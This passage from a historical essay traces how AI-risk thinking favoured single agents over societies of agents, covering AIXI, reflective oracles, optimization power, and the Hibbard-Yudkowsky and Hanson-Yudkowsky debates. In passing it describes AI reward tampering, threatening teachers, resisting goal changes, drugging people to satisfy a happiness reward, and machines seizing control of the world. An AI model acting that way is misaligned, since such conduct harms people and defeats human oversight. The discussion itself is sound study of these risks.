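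Now suppose the second coin is tails. Program A would have shown heads, so it drops out of the sum. AIXI has just chosen heads, so B will show tails next, and AIXI chooses tails and wins. Over a longer lifetime, AIXI would keep alternating between heads and tails and win every time.

AIXI's calculation uses only the rule that turns its past choices into the next coin, not the motive of the player in B or that player's theory about AIXI. A mechanical device that followed the same rule would correspond to the same program, with the same weight. AIXI can still respond cleverly to other players. If a program contained a trader who repays good treatment, AIXI would treat that trader well whenever it expected to profit in the long run. But it handles the trader as Crusoe handles the weather, which von Neumann and Morgenstern had said was impossible in a market.

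### When the other player is another AIXI

AIXI's sum includes only computable programs, and AIXI itself is not computable, so if a second AIXI replaces the player in program B, then in general no program in the sum describes the environment exactly. AIXI might still find a program that predicts the second AIXI fairly well, but the theorems that guarantee successful prediction no longer apply.

This is a case of the grain-of-truth problem in game theory. In 1993 the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved a theorem about players who repeat the same game forever. Each player starts with beliefs about the others' strategies, updates them and always chooses the best reply. If each player gives some probability to the strategies the others are actually using (the "grain of truth"), their play approaches a Nash equilibrium, in the sense that for any small number ε, they eventually reach a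 point where no player could gain more than ε by changing strategy alone.

It is hard to find a set of strategies that is large enough to be interesting and also contains the best replies to beliefs about that set. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) illustrates this with the prisoner's dilemma, which has the same structure as the game between the two firms. One set contains the strategies that cooperate until some fixed round, or until the other player defects, and defect forever afterwards. A player who expects an opponent to use one of these strategies will want to defect just before the opponent does, which is another strategy in the set. If the set also includes tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move, the best reply may no longer be in the set. Adding that reply creates new beliefs to reply to,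 and so on. An agent that predicts its environment in this way usually has to be more powerful than the environment, and two agents cannot each be more powerful than the other.

### Hutter's society of agents

Hutter knew about this gap, since Leike and colleagues credit the question to his 2009 list of open problems. He still assumed a society of interacting rational agents, living as software in a virtual world, from the start of *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter 2012), and he called this the default scenario in his conclusions. He wrote the paper to extend an article by the philosopher David Chalmers.

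He argued mainly from competition. The agents may start with many different goals, but computing resources are limited, so agents that want more resources tend to get more and spread, while others die out. Soon most of the society consists of agents that compete for resources and limit their hostility only when that serves them. Competition also favors intelligence, and AIXI is the most intelligent agent by Hutter's measure, so he expected the society to approach a "society of AIXIs", in which each member comes as close to AIXI as its computing power allows.

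People might suffer from this even if no single machine set out to harm them. If the virtual world grew by turning more and more matter into computers, people would compete with it for resources. Hutter thought their only option would probably be to flee, which would work only for a while. He thought resisting technology and market forces would be very difficult politically, though not impossible, and compared the problem to the slow progress on climate change. He also expected governments to stop paying his salary once a digital copy of him could do the same research almost for free.

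Hutter considered a virtual world with a single inhabitant, or one so tightly controlled that it resembled a single organism. He thought such a world might be more peaceful, but he set it aside and remarked that intelligence would need quite a different definition there. He therefore thought that his own definition of the ideal single agent belonged in a world of competing agents.

This is good evidence against the claim that the mathematics implies a single-agent picture. Hutter understood AIXI as well as anyone, and he did not draw that conclusion from it. But the same article contains some evidence that the mathematics made one agent easier to study. Hutter based his society on evolution, economics, and the assumption that a virtual world would at first resemble the present one. When he used AIXI itself, he mostly asked how an individual agent would behave. He asked whether it would trust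 a teacher, interfere with its own reward, improve itself, or threaten its teachers to get more reward, and he thought such threats likely. The last question on his list was how AIXIs would interact in general, and he did not answer it.

### Reflective oracles

Leike, like Hutter, was then at the Australian National University, while Taylor and Fallenstein worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the former Singularity Institute. To let agents of equal power reason about each other, Leike and colleagues used an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program can answer. Each question is whether a program T, given an input x, will output 1 with a probability greater than some number p. T may itself consult the oracle.

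This could lead to a paradox. A program could ask the oracle whether the program itself is more likely to output 1 or 0, and then output whichever is less likely, so any definite answer would be wrong. A reflective oracle avoids the paradox by answering at random, with equal chances. The program then outputs 1 with a probability of exactly one half, and the definition allows the oracle to give any answer when p equals the true probability. The same solution appears in matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. In equilibrium both players choose at random, because a predictable player can be beaten.

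Leike and colleagues then considered all environments that a program with access to such an oracle can compute. They proved that the weighted mixture of these environments is itself one of them, and that the oracle is also enough to compute an optimal policy for each. An agent that consults the oracle can therefore have a grain of truth about environments containing other agents like itself. Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), restates the result for "Bayesian agents of equal power". These agents are related to AIXI but differ from its original form, which still has no program that represents a copy of itself.

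What the agents achieve depends on what they know:

- If everyone knows the environment and everyone else's policy, there are policies that form a Nash equilibrium, even after moves that nobody actually makes.
- If Bayesian agents know which infinitely repeated game they are playing, and know that the others are Bayesian too, Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applies and they approach an equilibrium.
- If they don't know the game, they may never reach one.

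For the last case, Leike and colleagues returned to matching pennies. The player who wants a match keeps repeating heads, heads, tails, and the other always plays heads. The first wins two rounds out of three, but could win them all by sticking to heads. The second could also do much better by exploiting the first player's pattern. Each began with the belief that leaving its routine would very probably mean no reward for the rest of time, so neither ever tries anything else or discovers its mistake.

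The remedy is Thompson sampling, in which an agent repeatedly picks one hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current probability, and acts for a while as if it were true. This makes the agent experiment. Leike and colleagues proved that such agents approach an equilibrium in any computable environment with several agents, although they generally do not learn what would have happened in situations they never encountered. An equilibrium can also be a bad outcome, as when both players in the prisoner's dilemma example defect forever.

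The authors described their results as purely theoretical, though they also showed that a program could approximate a suitable oracle as closely as desired. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), which calls the 2016 article its conference version, says the earlier work concentrated on unknown games and so did not fully formulate or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. The 2025 paper claims to supply that solution.

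Even with the oracle, Leike and colleagues analyzed one agent at a time. For each agent, they combined the game and all the other agents' policies into a "subjective environment", then applied the ordinary theory of a single agent. The other players are still part of what the agent predicts, as in the coin example. But now all the players can predict one another on equal terms, so a theorist can study the combined result of their choices. This took an unusual new device and came seven years after Hutter stated the problem, which suggests how much easier it was to work with one agent.

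### Agents inside their environments

AIXI also cannot represent a competitor or an engineer who rewrites its program, because it takes its own policy to be fixed and assumes that nothing in the environment can overwrite it. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it a "Cartesian dualist", after René Descartes, who held that the mind is separate from the physical world. Bostrom's paperclip machine resists people who want to change its goal, so it must be able to foresee such a change. AIXI is a poor model of Bostrom's machine in this respect, even though both are single agents pursuing a single goal.

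The most direct fix is for the agent to predict its own actions along with everything else, using the same weights for programs. Researchers had usually assumed without proof that this would fail. The 2025 paper examines the idea in detail.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) develops embedded agents of this kind for worlds with many agents. Each agent's hypotheses are programs for a whole universe that includes the agent and can include others like it. One version relies on reflective oracles. The paper proves that groups of these agents converge to an equilibrium in which an agent's beliefs can connect its own choice with the choices of others. In the coin example, by contrast, AIXI's next choice could give it no information about the coin it was about to see.

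## Optimization power at the Singularity Institute, 2001 to 2013

AIXI describes an intelligent machine without referring to human psychology. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, looked for a looser description that would cover more kinds of things. He proposed measuring a process's optimization power by how few of the possible outcomes would have suited it as well as the one it produced. The process need not be a machine or even have a single body, but the Institute's writers used the idea mainly to discuss one powerful AI.

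### From minds to optimization processes

The Institute's early vocabulary was psychological. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) wrote that the field of AI aimed to create "a human-equivalent or transhuman mind", and he described the cognitive architecture that would make such a mind benevolent. Part of the work discusses how AI psychology would probably differ from human psychology.

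Three years later, in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a powerful AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had grown up farther together. He warned at the start that he still called the system an artificial intelligence, although "Friendly Really Powerful Optimization Process" would be more accurate. In a mailing-list message that June, *Collective Volition* (2004), he again called the planned AI an optimization process and added that human beings do not maximize expected utility.

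Yudkowsky explained the choice in a blog post, *Optimization* (2008). He wrote that people can argue forever about whether a machine is really intelligent, but if it wipes out humanity, "you are still dead". The new term avoided that argument and also covered natural selection, which designs animals without having a mind. Under the post, a commenter called Will pointed out that what a car-maker can build depends on the society around him. Yudkowsky agreed, saying that building a nuclear power plant "takes an economy and a history of science", and gave this as another reason for writing "optimization process" rather than just "optimizer".

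So by 2008 at the latest, he had a concept that he knew covered whole economies. In the post itself he applied it to evolution, human engineers and machines. In all three cases, an observer can often predict the result more easily than the steps. Someone playing against Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, can be fairly sure that it will win without being able to guess its moves. By contrast, nobody can predict where the balls will stop after a billiards shot without following the collisions.

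### Counting outcomes

*Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), another of Yudkowsky's posts, turns the idea into a number. The calculation needs a list of possible outcomes and a ranking of them from the process's point of view. If x is the outcome that the process achieves, its optimization power in bits is:

OP(x) = −log₂ (number of outcomes ranked at least as high as x ÷ number of all possible outcomes)

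Each extra bit halves the size of the target. A process that achieves the second-best of eight outcomes has hit a target of two in eight, which is 2 bits. A one-in-a-million outcome takes log₂(1,000,000), or 19.9 bits, which Yudkowsky rounded to 20. When there are too many outcomes to count, weights assigned to regions of possibilities replace the counts. Either way, the number measures how surprising such a good result would be if nothing had steered towards it.

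The same calculation works for a company. If a delivery firm has 20 yes-or-no decisions to make for next year, such as whether to open a certain depot, it has 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible plans. If it picks a plan that only 1,023 others match or beat on profit, its target was 1,024 plans, or one in every 1,024, so it exerted 10 bits of optimization power. The result is the same whether a founder, a committee or a computer program found the plan.

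The score depends heavily on how the plans are ranked. If they are ranked by drivers' wages, and a quarter of the possible plans pay the drivers at least as much as the chosen one, the same firm with the same plan scores 2 bits. Somebody therefore has to decide what the firm wants before measuring how well it gets it. For a mind with unknown preferences, Yudkowsky proposed inferring them from part of the evidence and using them to predict the rest. He thought talk of goals was justified if it shortened the total description of what happens. Many firms would pass that test easily, since economists routinely predict what firms will do by assuming they want profit.

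### Three directors without a ranking

Some groups have no ranking to infer. Suppose that three directors must choose between plans A, B and C by majority vote:

- Director 1 prefers A to B and B to C.
- Director 2 prefers B to C and C to A.
- Director 3 prefers C to A and A to B.

Each director's preferences are consistent, but the majority's preferences are circular, because A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one.

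If the board adopts A, its optimization power going by direct votes is 0.58 bits, because two of the three plans, A itself and C, do at least as well as A. It would get the same score for adopting B or C. If we follow the chain of victories instead, every plan ranks at least as high as every other, so the board scores zero whichever plan it adopts.

A real board would still reach a decision, because somebody sets the order of the votes. If A faces B first, A wins and then loses to C. If B faces C first, the board ends up with A, and if C faces A first, it ends up with B. A chair who knows how the directors will vote can get any of the three plans adopted. An observer would predict the outcome better from the chair's preferences than from the board's, so the formula would again describe one person.

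Yudkowsky considered a similar case in biology. One version of a gene may displace a second, which displaces a third, which displaces the first. He wrote in *Optimization* that nobody can interpret such a system as optimizing while it goes through the cycle, unless the intermediate states are themselves valuable. A commenter, Lara Foster, objected that people have circular preferences too. Her example was a man who leaves life on the street for a secure job, gets bored and wants the street again. Others replied that the man had learned what security was like, or that his circumstances had changed.

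Yudkowsky did not hold individuals to the strict standard either. He had written that June that neither evolution nor human beings have consistent utility functions, and that calling them optimization processes is an approximation. If the approximation is good enough for a species and for a person, an occasional circular vote is no reason to reject it for a parliament or a firm. Requiring a single ranking makes the concept easier to apply to a machine with a programmed goal, but it excludes only groups whose members disagree in an unstable way. Philosophers separately debate when a group counts as an agent.

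Yudkowsky had already worked on the hardest group in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, which is about finding a common direction in the wishes of six billion people. He used "muddle" for wishes that contradict themselves and "spread" for wishes that nobody can predict. He rejected a simple majority vote because a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. If the wishes were too chaotic, the AI should call a programmer or shut down safely rather than guess.

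He gave no scale for comparing the strength of one person's wish with another's, a gap that von Neumann and Morgenstern had left. Before he finished the document, he also decided that the AI might adopt these rules later but would not start with them. He saw that humanity might have no single will, but his remedy was for one machine to work out where people's wishes would converge, with direct voting to follow once people were wise enough. The starting procedure included no bargaining among the people themselves.

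### How much of the world is the optimizer?

The formula assigns a number to an outcome but doesn't identify who or what should get credit for it. Will, the commenter who had raised the point about the car-maker, asked Yudkowsky to imagine two identical computers buried on the moon, only one of which has enough energy nearby to get itself out. The two would have very different effects on the future, so either identical machines can differ in optimization power or the energy counts as part of the process. Will asked how much of the universe one would have to include to get a unique answer.

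A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* raised the same difficulty in another way, asking how the concept differed from wealth and power, which also let people achieve unlikely goals. In a reply addressed to "Robin", presumably the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky said that he defined intelligence as optimization power divided by the resources used, not as raw optimization power. He explained elsewhere that a person who loses his limbs loses power, but must be very intelligent if he can still shape the world as he wishes.

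That answer separates skill from means only after someone has decided what counts as part of the process and what counts as its resources. The distinction is fairly clear for a program on a single computer, but a company's employees, suppliers and patents could be counted as either. When Yudkowsky compared Deep Blue with the chess champion Garry Kasparov, he treated the program as the optimizer and suggested comparing its programmers, perhaps together with the economy that made the hardware, with natural selection. This is reasonable for comparing chess players, but for deciding what might endanger the world, it matters whether the "powerful optimization process" is a program alone or a program together with the firm that runs it, pays for its electricity and acts on its advice.

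### Technical objections and later measures

A process's score can change with the set of outcomes counted as possible, even if the process stays the same. Suppose the delivery firm adds five decisions to its list of 20, each with only one sensible answer, such as whether to put fuel in the vans. There are now 2²⁵ possible plans, but still only 1,024 that do at least as well as the chosen one. The longer list raises the firm's score from 10 bits to 15.

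Weighting the plans by how likely they would be without any optimization removes the absurd ones, but it also requires specifying what would have happened by default. A critic commenting on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) observed that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, so a measure has to account for the surroundings. But the critic thought that working out the right default was most of the original problem.

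The formula also leaves out resources. A program that tries every possibility gets the highest score because it eventually finds the best one. A participant in the 2012 discussion *How to measure optimisation power* defended the formula by pointing out that it counts only what a system achieves. A machine that will be destroyed in a year scores zero if its search needs ten years. This defence works for a particular machine with a particular deadline, but it doesn't give a single score for an algorithm, because the score depends on how long the algorithm searches.

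Shane Legg, co-author of the universal intelligence score, made a more basic objection in the comments on *Optimization*. He argued that the size of a target is a poor guide to how hard it is to hit. A tiny target in a vast space is trivial to find if the ground slopes smoothly towards it, while a larger target in a smaller space may be nearly impossible to find. An example from the 2012 discussion compares two tasks. One is to find the number that, added to a given number, makes a required total. The other is to find the combination of true and false values that makes a complicated logical formula true. The tasks can be set up so that a random guess is equally likely to succeed at either, and both solutions then score the same number of bits. A pocket calculator can do the first task, but nobody knows a fast general method for the second.

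Yudkowsky replied that difficulty depends on who is searching, and that chess might look trivial to a much better mind. Legg was not persuaded. He wrote that simple algorithms on modest hardware could get enormous scores, and that nobody would call them powerful minds. Legg seems right if the score is meant to measure the mind, as Yudkowsky had proposed. The score works better as a measure of how far the world has moved towards what some process prefers, and it can be applied to a firm or a market as well as to a machine.

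The bits also measure only how few outcomes are at least as good as the one achieved, not how much better it is. If half of all possible plans already achieve 99% of the possible benefit, another 100 bits will gain almost nothing. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* tried to correct this by using utilities in place of a ranking. One version compares every outcome with the worst one, so adding a terrible outcome that could never happen changes the result. Another, based on work by the researcher John Wentworth, translates expected utility into bits. Multiplying all the utilities by ten multiplies the bits by ten, even though the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem leaves the unit of utility arbitrary. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* ends its review without settling on a measure. Yudkowsky had never expected exact figures outside small, formal problems and offered his measure as an ideal to approximate.

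### Corporations, states and the "machine superoptimizer"

By 2012 the vocabulary had spread to the Institute's academic papers. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) argued that people associate intelligence with good qualities and so expect a very intelligent machine to be honest or modest. They replaced "machine superintelligence" with "machine superoptimizer", meaning a machine extremely good at achieving its goals, whatever they are, in a wide variety of environments. They noted that the underlying concept could apply to "any agent—human, animal, machine, or otherwise".

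Muehlhauser and Helm's main thought experiment nevertheless has a single agent, an unstoppable genie that gives you fifty years to supply a moral theory and will then enforce it literally throughout the universe. They explain in a footnote that they discuss one AI for simplicity and because they had no space to examine several. They add that several AIs might compete for resources for years or decades, with consequences that "could be even more unpredictable". The footnote is unusually direct evidence that convenience played a part in their focus on a single AI.

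In December of that year a LessWrong user called sbenthall asked why organizations did not count. *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity* argues that organizations have preferences, as economists model them, and a great deal of optimization power. They also buy computers, hire analysts and fund AI research to make themselves more intelligent. On this argument, anyone who fears a self-improving intelligence with inhuman goals should already worry about organizations. As a newcomer, sbenthall understood that political arguments were unwelcome on the forum, and so chose the broad word "organizations". This is one person's impression, but it suggests that etiquette as well as theory affected how people there talked about institutions.

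The post quotes a conversation with Luke Muehlhauser, who then led the Institute and wrote on the forum as lukeprog. He was apparently speaking of corporations, and sbenthall substituted the wider term. Muehlhauser used "super-human intelligence" only for an agent at least as good as people at nearly every skill they use to reach their goals, such as proving theorems, social manipulation, and composing music. He said some corporations were better than the average person at digging oil wells, but none was that versatile. He added that corporations consist of people, so they inherit human irrationality, and that their members' brains have to fit inside skulls, while an AI could fill a warehouse.

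sbenthall answered that a company has no need to compose music unless its goals require it, and that companies already own warehouses full of computers. On the first point sbenthall has the better of it. An oil company can change the world a great deal without writing a symphony, and it can hire a composer if it wants one. Muehlhauser's remark about skulls is stronger, because it concerns how far an organization can improve. A commenter made a related point about diminishing returns, citing the physicist Geoffrey West's finding that profit per employee falls as companies grow. "Yet they rule the world anyway," somebody replied. Both may be right, since the reply is about how much power organizations have now and West's finding is about whether that power can grow explosively.

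Yudkowsky was interested in explosive growth, which gave him a theoretical reason to set societies aside. In June 2008 he had argued that people accumulate science and technology while their brains stay much the same. An AI that could rewrite its own design would be improving the thing that makes the improvements. In his 2013 paper *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, he identified the returns on "cognitive reinvestment" as the key issue. If those returns are high enough, a self-improving machine deserves more attention than a slow-moving ministry. But this conclusion depends on a premise about feedback that the measure of optimization does not supply, and the premise would hold equally for ten such machines controlled by ten competing firms.

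He had other reasons for leaving governments and political movements aside. People occasionally asked him what would happen if al-Qaeda's programmers wrote an AI. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* he answered that well-meaning university researchers with venture capital were far more likely to do it first, and that the outcome would be the same, because neither group would know how to give a machine the goal they intended. He thought arguments about politics were satisfying and useless. People on the SL4 mailing list had to donate to the Institute, at a rate of $10 for 48 hours, before speculating about what humanity's extrapolated wishes would be. Technical discussion and pointing out problems remained free.

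If nobody can give a machine any chosen goal, arguing over which goal to choose is premature, but that still leaves open why several groups might be hurrying. Yudkowsky's own plan assumed a race, since the Institute had to finish before somebody else carelessly built a self-improving system. When he considered conflict between careful projects, he wrote that a determined altruist can always find a way to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. Altruists can do this because their payoffs differ from those of self-interested players. In the earlier game between two firms, if each manager cared equally about both firms' results, keeping the human supervisors would be the better choice whatever the other did, but managers who answer only to their own shareholders would still automate.

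The Institute's 2010 overview paid more attention to institutions, as bodies that would have to manage the danger. Yudkowsky and colleagues wrote that society as a whole has to deal with major technological risks, and they warned of an arms race that the competitor most willing to sacrifice safety for speed might win. They wanted researchers to model AI risk with tools from game theory and economics. In their account, the AIs themselves might cause human extinction while "optimizing the Earth for their goals". The Institute's primary approach remained designing AI with stable, benevolent motives, and they described the organization as too small to carry out the whole programme itself.

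## Two early disputes over the unit of analysis, 2003 and 2008

Before the Institute's 2010 overview, two critics had told Yudkowsky that he was analysing the wrong thing. In 2003 Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison who later found the bias in Legg and Hutter's intelligence score, argued that the decisive actors would be the corporations and governments that owned the machines. In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson argued that AI would change the world through an economy of competing producers. Yudkowsky answered both at length, and his answers explain why he concentrated on one machine.

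### Hibbard's case for politics

Hibbard (2003) objected to the Singularity Institute's published advice on building a benevolent AI in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, which he posted to two mailing lists on 9 May. *Creating Friendly AI* had predicted that any regulations Congress adopted would be unworkable, and that the most advanced projects would attract the brightest researchers, who would be the most likely to handle the problem well. Hibbard called the neglect of politics "a fundamental error".

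Hibbard expected wealthy and powerful people to realize that superintelligence would upset their position, and to try to control its arrival. The breakthrough ideas might come from well-meaning individual researchers, but wealthy organizations would read them, buy them or, if they were governments, seize them. The most powerful AIs would run on computers costing $5 billion, not on a researcher's $5,000 desktop. The owners of those computers would therefore choose the AIs' values, which would be profit for a corporation and political or military power for a government. Hibbard thought only a strong public movement could make these organizations protect everyone else's interests, by pushing governments to regulate AI and set up an agency to monitor its development.

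He saw a political problem even in the wording of the Institute's guidelines. They used terms such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken" without defining them precisely, and left programmers or the AI to work out what they meant. A company could then define the terms to suit itself and still claim to follow the guidelines.

Hibbard's picture of the machine itself was close to the single-agent one. In a message of 11 May, Hibbard (2003) described an AI as an information process with values that it tries to satisfy. It learns from reinforcement, meaning rewards and penalties, and uses a model of the world to work out which of its actions led to which results. The danger was still a powerful system with the wrong values, but Hibbard also explained how the system would come to have them. In Bostrom's paperclip story, published the same year, those values came from a programming mistake.

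### "There is nothing to fight over"

Yudkowsky (2003) replied within a day, in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*. He thought that few people want to destroy the world and that the problem was people doing it by accident. On the struggle over values, he wrote, "There is nothing to fight over." He argued that anyone who knows how to give an AI a chosen set of values also knows how to give it values that represent humanity fairly. People without that knowledge will lose control of the machine whatever values they try to install, so they would only be fighting over "who gets to commit suicide".

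The part about losing control is persuasive if the technical problem is as hard as Yudkowsky believed. The other part is incomplete, because a company that knows how to build a fair AI may still prefer a profitable one. Yudkowsky relied here on a judgement about character, finding it hard to believe that anyone who had mastered such an art would use it for something "so small and mean". He also expected such people to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma because they understood it deeply, much as he expected determined altruists to, but understanding the dilemma doesn't by itself change the payoffs.

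Yudkowsky then listed six assumptions that he thought Hibbard's politics depended on, and rejected all of them:

- AIs are tools that amplify their users' short-term goals.
- An AI's power is proportional to its computing resources, and everyone has access to much the same kind of AI.
- No AI improves itself rapidly and there is no "first" AI, because everyone's technology advances at roughly the same rate.
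- Anyone can give an AI any morality they like.
- Government employees can look at a design and tell whether it is safe.
- Builders and society disagree about choices that officials can understand, and these disagreements matter more than how competent the builders are.

Hibbard denied saying that the goals were short-term or that building a safe AI was easy, and he answered the point about rapid improvement with "Where did this come from?" He did believe that powerful organizations would obtain the essential algorithms, since nobody had kept important algorithms secret for long, and that officials could regulate AI as they regulate nuclear power. On the last point he gave two examples. An AI built to maximize profit might empower its owners at everyone else's expense, and one built for military victory might kill many people.

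Both examples assume that the AI does what its owners want, which Yudkowsky doubted. He also wrote in his reply that programs with major social effects, owned by powerful organizations but incapable of rapid self-improvement, were "not the kind of AI I worry about". If such programs raised questions that officials could understand and voters could dispute, he might write the matter off as "ordinary politics". He therefore left corporations out because of his view about which machines were dangerous, although he knew that corporations would own them.

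### One enforceable regulation

On 26 May, Yudkowsky challenged Hibbard to describe one regulation, in enough detail to enforce, that would improve the chances of a good outcome if a government tried to enforce it. He said that every advocate of regulation had so far failed to do this. Hibbard (2003) answered three days later, after admitting that he had no practical experience of politics, regulation or law enforcement.

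Hibbard's draft applied to any machine that learns and can perform at least N mathematical operations per second. It required such a machine to have "human happiness" as its only initial reinforcement value. Experts in human behaviour would train a program to recognize happiness in faces, voices and body language, and that program would supply the machine's reward. He guessed that N should be about 10¹⁵, which he hoped would exclude machines much more intelligent than people. Weather models that don't learn would be exempt, and other harmless programs could apply for an exemption.

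He suggested two ways to enforce the rule. Under the stricter one, only a government project modeled on the Manhattan Project could develop learning machines above the limit. Powerful chips would contain a device to detect their use in a large cluster on a single problem, and would stop working unless the cluster had an inspection certificate. Under the looser one, the government would also license outside projects and place inspectors inside their design teams. Treaties would extend the system to other countries, with an international body similar to the nuclear inspectorate.

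Yudkowsky objected to the reward, arguing that a machine rewarded for seeing happy faces could get its reward by drugging people, or by replacing them with "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". The machine would seem to work well until it was powerful enough to do either. Hibbard (2003) replied on 30 May that an intelligent machine would know better, because its model of the world would connect happiness with family life, food, freedom and a meaningful vocation. He compared this with how he valued the happiness in his wife's voice without wanting to replace her with a doll and a tape recording.

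Yudkowsky had the better argument. A machine can understand exactly what people mean by happiness and still pursue whatever its reward program detects. But his objection applies to the value Hibbard wrote into the rule, not to the licences, inspectors and chip certificates, which could enforce a different rule. Yudkowsky briefly suggested one himself when he wrote that, if he were given to passing regulations, he would prohibit Hibbard's reinforcement architecture. The number in the draft is also out of date. Hibbard expected progress in chips to stop at around 10¹² operations per second, but a single data-centre chip now performs about 10¹⁵ at low precision.

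Yudkowsky also thought Congress was dangerous because it could not understand how little it knew. Hibbard answered that everyone would have to decide whether to trust their elected representatives or the Institute. In a later note below his original critique, he accused the Institute's side of contempt for the democratic process, "based on contempt for the general public". But Yudkowsky had as low an opinion of nearly everyone who might build an AI as he had of Congress, so a special dislike of democracy isn't needed to explain his position.

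### Goertzel's diagnosis

On 23 May, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel suggested that the two sides were disagreeing about how fast AI would advance. Hibbard (2003) quoted him three days later. In a hard takeoff, a radical insight into AI design lets one system improve itself very quickly, whereas in a soft takeoff researchers approach true AI gradually. Goertzel thought a soft takeoff offers many obvious safeguards that a hard takeoff does not, such as regulation and careful peer review. He thought Hibbard was exploring those safeguards, while much of what the Institute said was more relevant to a hard takeoff. Goertzel expected something in between and was not reassured by that prospect.

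Hibbard agreed that this was the right place to start. He expected years or decades to pass between the first intelligent machines and the singularity. Machines would have to connect words with sights, sounds and other experience before they could reason intelligently, and they would need more experience to learn good judgement. He also admitted that if the public and the government had no time to react, regulation would come too late. Yudkowsky had already named a hard takeoff and a "first" AI as points where he and Hibbard differed, so both men's statements support Goertzel.

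Hibbard's plan for regulation could also fail because of competition between states, even with a slow takeoff. When critics asked about countries that would not regulate AI, he called this "a disturbing problem" and hoped that democracies would cooperate better by the time it mattered. He also thought that democracies might develop advanced AI first because they were richer.

Goertzel's diagnosis explains the dispute over what governments could do once intelligent machines existed, but it explains less about the years before. Even if the last stage takes a weekend, somebody has to decide beforehand who gets the money and the computers, and how much time the builders may spend on safety. Hibbard (2005) made this point in *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines*. He credited Goertzel with asking how soon the intelligence explosion would follow the first machines with a public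 impact. If the interval was very short, Hibbard warned, "those who control the machines" might control the world before an informed public could agree on a policy. He therefore wanted to build a public movement urgently, whereas Yudkowsky drew nearly the opposite lesson from a fast takeoff.

In the 2005 essay, Hibbard also argued more broadly that societies had moved towards equality partly because people are roughly equal in intelligence, and that much more intelligent machines would end this. He feared that machines would rule the world "for themselves or more likely for a human elite". Intelligent weapons would let a small group rule without the cooperation of citizen soldiers. Twenty years later, Kulveit and colleagues made a similar argument, that institutions serve people less well once the institutions stop depending on them.

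That December, Hibbard (2005), in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, turned to Yudkowsky's plan for an AI that would act on humanity's extrapolated wishes. Since the plan discouraged people from fighting over the design, Hibbard took it to mean that the Institute must develop AI before anybody else. He thought this unlikely, given competitors such as Google, IBM, Microsoft, the American Department of Defense and the Japanese government. He also thought that if the Institute did win, the American government would take over its project. As an example, he cited George Davida, a professor in Milwaukee whose work the government tried to suppress after he applied for a patent on an encryption device in 1977. Hibbard noted that the government later more or less gave up trying to suppress research on cryptography, so the example only partly supports his argument.

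He made a better point about the plan's rule that the AI should stop if people's wishes were too chaotic. Stopping would not prevent other groups from creating a superintelligence by a different method, so the rule would protect the world only if no one else was about to succeed.

Hibbard and Yudkowsky both expected that machines would eventually improve very quickly and that a superintelligence with the wrong values could be fatal. They disagreed about how long the world would have to respond and whether owners could give a machine the values they intended. Their positions on these two questions, which did not come from rational-agent theory, determined which unit each man studied. Institutions are the natural unit to study if owners can choose a machine's values and the public has time to influence the owners, but the design of a single machine is what matters if nobody can choose its values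 and it soon surpasses everyone else.

### Hanson's economy of many minds

Five years later, Yudkowsky argued about similar questions with Hanson, a professor at George Mason University who wrote on the same blog, Overcoming Bias. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts from late 2008 and a transcript of their 2011 in-person debate. "Foom" was their word for an AI improving its own abilities very quickly.

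Hanson had been working on the economics of machine intelligence since the 1990s. He was especially interested in brain emulations, which he called ems: scans of human brains that run as software and can do whatever the original person could do. In his model, as Yudkowsky summarized it, owners can freely convert computers into skilled labour. A textbook formula for the output of an economy shows why this matters:

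Y = A × K^(1/3) × L^(2/3)

Y is output, K is capital such as machines and buildings, L is labour, and A is the level of technology. If capital doubles while the number of workers stays the same, output rises by only 26%, because 2^(1/3) is about 1.26. If firms can manufacture workers as well, they can double both, which doubles output. They can then invest the extra output in more machines and workers. Hanson concluded that the world economy might take between a month and a year to double.

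No agent in this economy has to be smarter than a human. Growth comes from the number of workers and the speed of investment, and it is spread across many firms that buy from each other. The model uses the same rational agents as von Neumann and Morgenstern, but in large numbers. Yudkowsky objected that it left out an agent smarter than any existing human, and the question of whether that agent could invent still smarter ones.

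Hanson also used historical growth rates. He estimated that the human population and its output doubled roughly every 250,000 years when people lived by hunting, every 900 years once they farmed, and every 15 years in the industrial era. The shift to farming made growth more than 200 times faster, and the shift to industry made it about 60 times faster again. Another jump of similar size would cut the doubling time to between about three weeks and three months. Hanson therefore expected a change that most economists would find astonishing, but he disagreed with Yudkowsky about whether a single project would bring it about.

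Two or three transitions are very little evidence for a pattern, and Yudkowsky did not think such curves could settle the matter. He later explained his objection with the first man-made nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942. A chain reaction fades if k, the average number of neutrons that each neutron leads to, is below 1, and grows if k is above 1. Enrico Fermi, the physicist in charge, stopped raising k at 1.0006, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly only because a small share of the neutrons came out late. If the neutrons released immediately had produced the same k on their own, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. Someone who had seen only the earlier graph of neutron levels could not have known that such fast growth was possible.

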